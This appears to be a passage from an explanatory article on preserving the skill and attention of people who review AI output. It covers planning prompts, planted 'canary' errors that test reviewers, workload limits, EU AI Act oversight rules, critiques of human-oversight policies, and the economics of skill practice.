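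The experiment took about 15 minutes and measured how much people relied on AI. It didn't test them without AI afterwards, so it can't show whether cognitive forcing preserves skill.

### Hints and planning prompts

A tool can also withhold the complete answer until the user has done some work. The guided tutor that gave school students hints largely avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to their learning. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students had no immediate advantage but gained the most on a later task without AI.

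Kewenig and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ran a randomised trial with 297 workers, each of whom wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half the workers had to specify the intended reader, the purpose and the scope, then choose a structure and an approach, before the AI wrote a draft. An AI judge scored their briefs 0.09 points higher than the other workers' briefs on a scale from 1 to 4. On the second brief, when nobody had the planning prompts, the same workers still scored 0.07 points higher.

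These gains are small, and the first one took extra time. Workers with the prompts spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, though both groups spent about 11 minutes on the second. The workers with prompts also rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, even though they had done better.

Everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so the trial suggests that people learned to direct AI better, but not that they could write or judge a brief better without it. Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked the workers which topics they had written about and found some evidence that those who had used the prompts remembered better. But only about half the workers replied, and remembering a topic is a very easy test.

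Ready answers can sometimes teach people too. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised with an AI tool that showed them examples of good writing. They put in less effort while practising but later wrote better cover letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors. So hints are not always better than answers, particularly when learners don't yet know what good work looks like.

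### Planted errors

An employer can test whether reviewers would catch serious mistakes by planting some in the AI work they check. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Airport security already uses this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

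Ordinary review records are harder to interpret than results from planted errors. If a reviewer starts approving 99% of an AI's decisions instead of 90%, the AI may have improved or she may have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether reviewers have stopped asking for more information when the stakes rise, or whether reviews are getting faster, though people also get faster with experience. If the reviewer still catches most planted errors, she is probably paying attention.

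A reliable test needs a lot of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average will catch 13 to 19 out of 20 about 95% of the time, so a score of 13 one month needn't mean she is getting worse. The errors also have to vary, or she will learn to spot the planted ones while missing new kinds of mistake. And someone has to remove every planted error she misses before it reaches a patient or customer.

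Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results in performance reviews, and people might then focus on raising their scores instead of checking well. Employers could reduce this problem by using the results only to plan training and workloads.

### Rotation and limits on workload

Even a skilled reviewer may miss errors when tired or hurried. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. Alternating between the two versions gives people variety and practice, and lets their employer regularly measure what they can do alone. These measures slow the work and require extra staff.

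Employers can also reduce the number of decisions that reach a reviewer. They can let an AI agent act alone within fixed limits, group related actions into one review, and automate checks that don't require judgement. Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day for 300 approval requests, or one minute for each. If fixed limits and automatic checks handle 270 of them, she can spend ten minutes on each of the other 30. This helps only if the 270 didn't need her attention.

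Even a reviewer with enough time may have a reason to approve work too readily. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing output targets that discourage careful checking and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the AI's work is approved. Finding such a reviewer is difficult with personal agents, because the person who approves each step is usually the one who wants the task finished. A separate reviewer solves this problem but may use up much of the time the agent saved.

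### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

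Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

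Telling people about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, a hospital can undermine a well-designed warning by giving a doctor only one minute per scan.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Studies have also found that automation bias persists after training and explicit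 instructions to check the system.

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by making a flawed algorithm look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it never changes a decision, and that if it does change decisions, the court should have examined its quality more closely. Oversight rules can also shift the blame for an algorithm's errors from the officials who chose it to the employee who approved its output.

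Not all the evidence supports Green. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the general criticism is strong enough that a government shouldn't assume oversight works just because it has appointed an overseer. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works and get public approval. That evidence could become outdated if overseers later lost their skills, so agencies would need to repeat the tests.

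The AI Act does not explicitly require overseers to keep their skills. Article 26 comes closest. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A court might interpret this as a continuing duty, so that someone who had lost the necessary competence could no longer do the job. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires unaided practice or periodic retesting.

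Organisations that provide or use AI already have to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. But a radiologist can understand AI well and still lose the ability to read a scan without it. Airline pilots face much stricter rules and must prove their competence repeatedly. The unfinished European standards could include something similar, such as a yearly test in which overseers judge cases without AI.

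### Who pays for practice

Without such a rule, a firm may save money by letting skills fade. Suppose practice costs it £60,000 a year and prevents errors that would cost £100,000 a year on average. If the firm would bear only £40,000 of the cost of those errors and its customers the rest, cancelling the practice saves the firm £20,000 a year but costs its customers £60,000. Managers with short horizons have even less reason to pay for practice, and rival firms can hire away the people who have kept their skills.

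If users prefer tools that answer immediately, a software company that makes them wait or think before getting an answer may lose customers to its rivals, even if its users make fewer serious mistakes.

One solution is to make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. If the firm in the example were liable for £70,000 of the £100,000, the practice would be worth its cost. But liability is a weak incentive when failures are rare or victims can't prove what went wrong. In such cases, a rule that applied to every firm would work better, because no firm could undercut its competitors by skipping the practice. The rule should require people to pass a test without AI, since a firm could meet a requirement for AI-free hours by giving its staff easy work during them.
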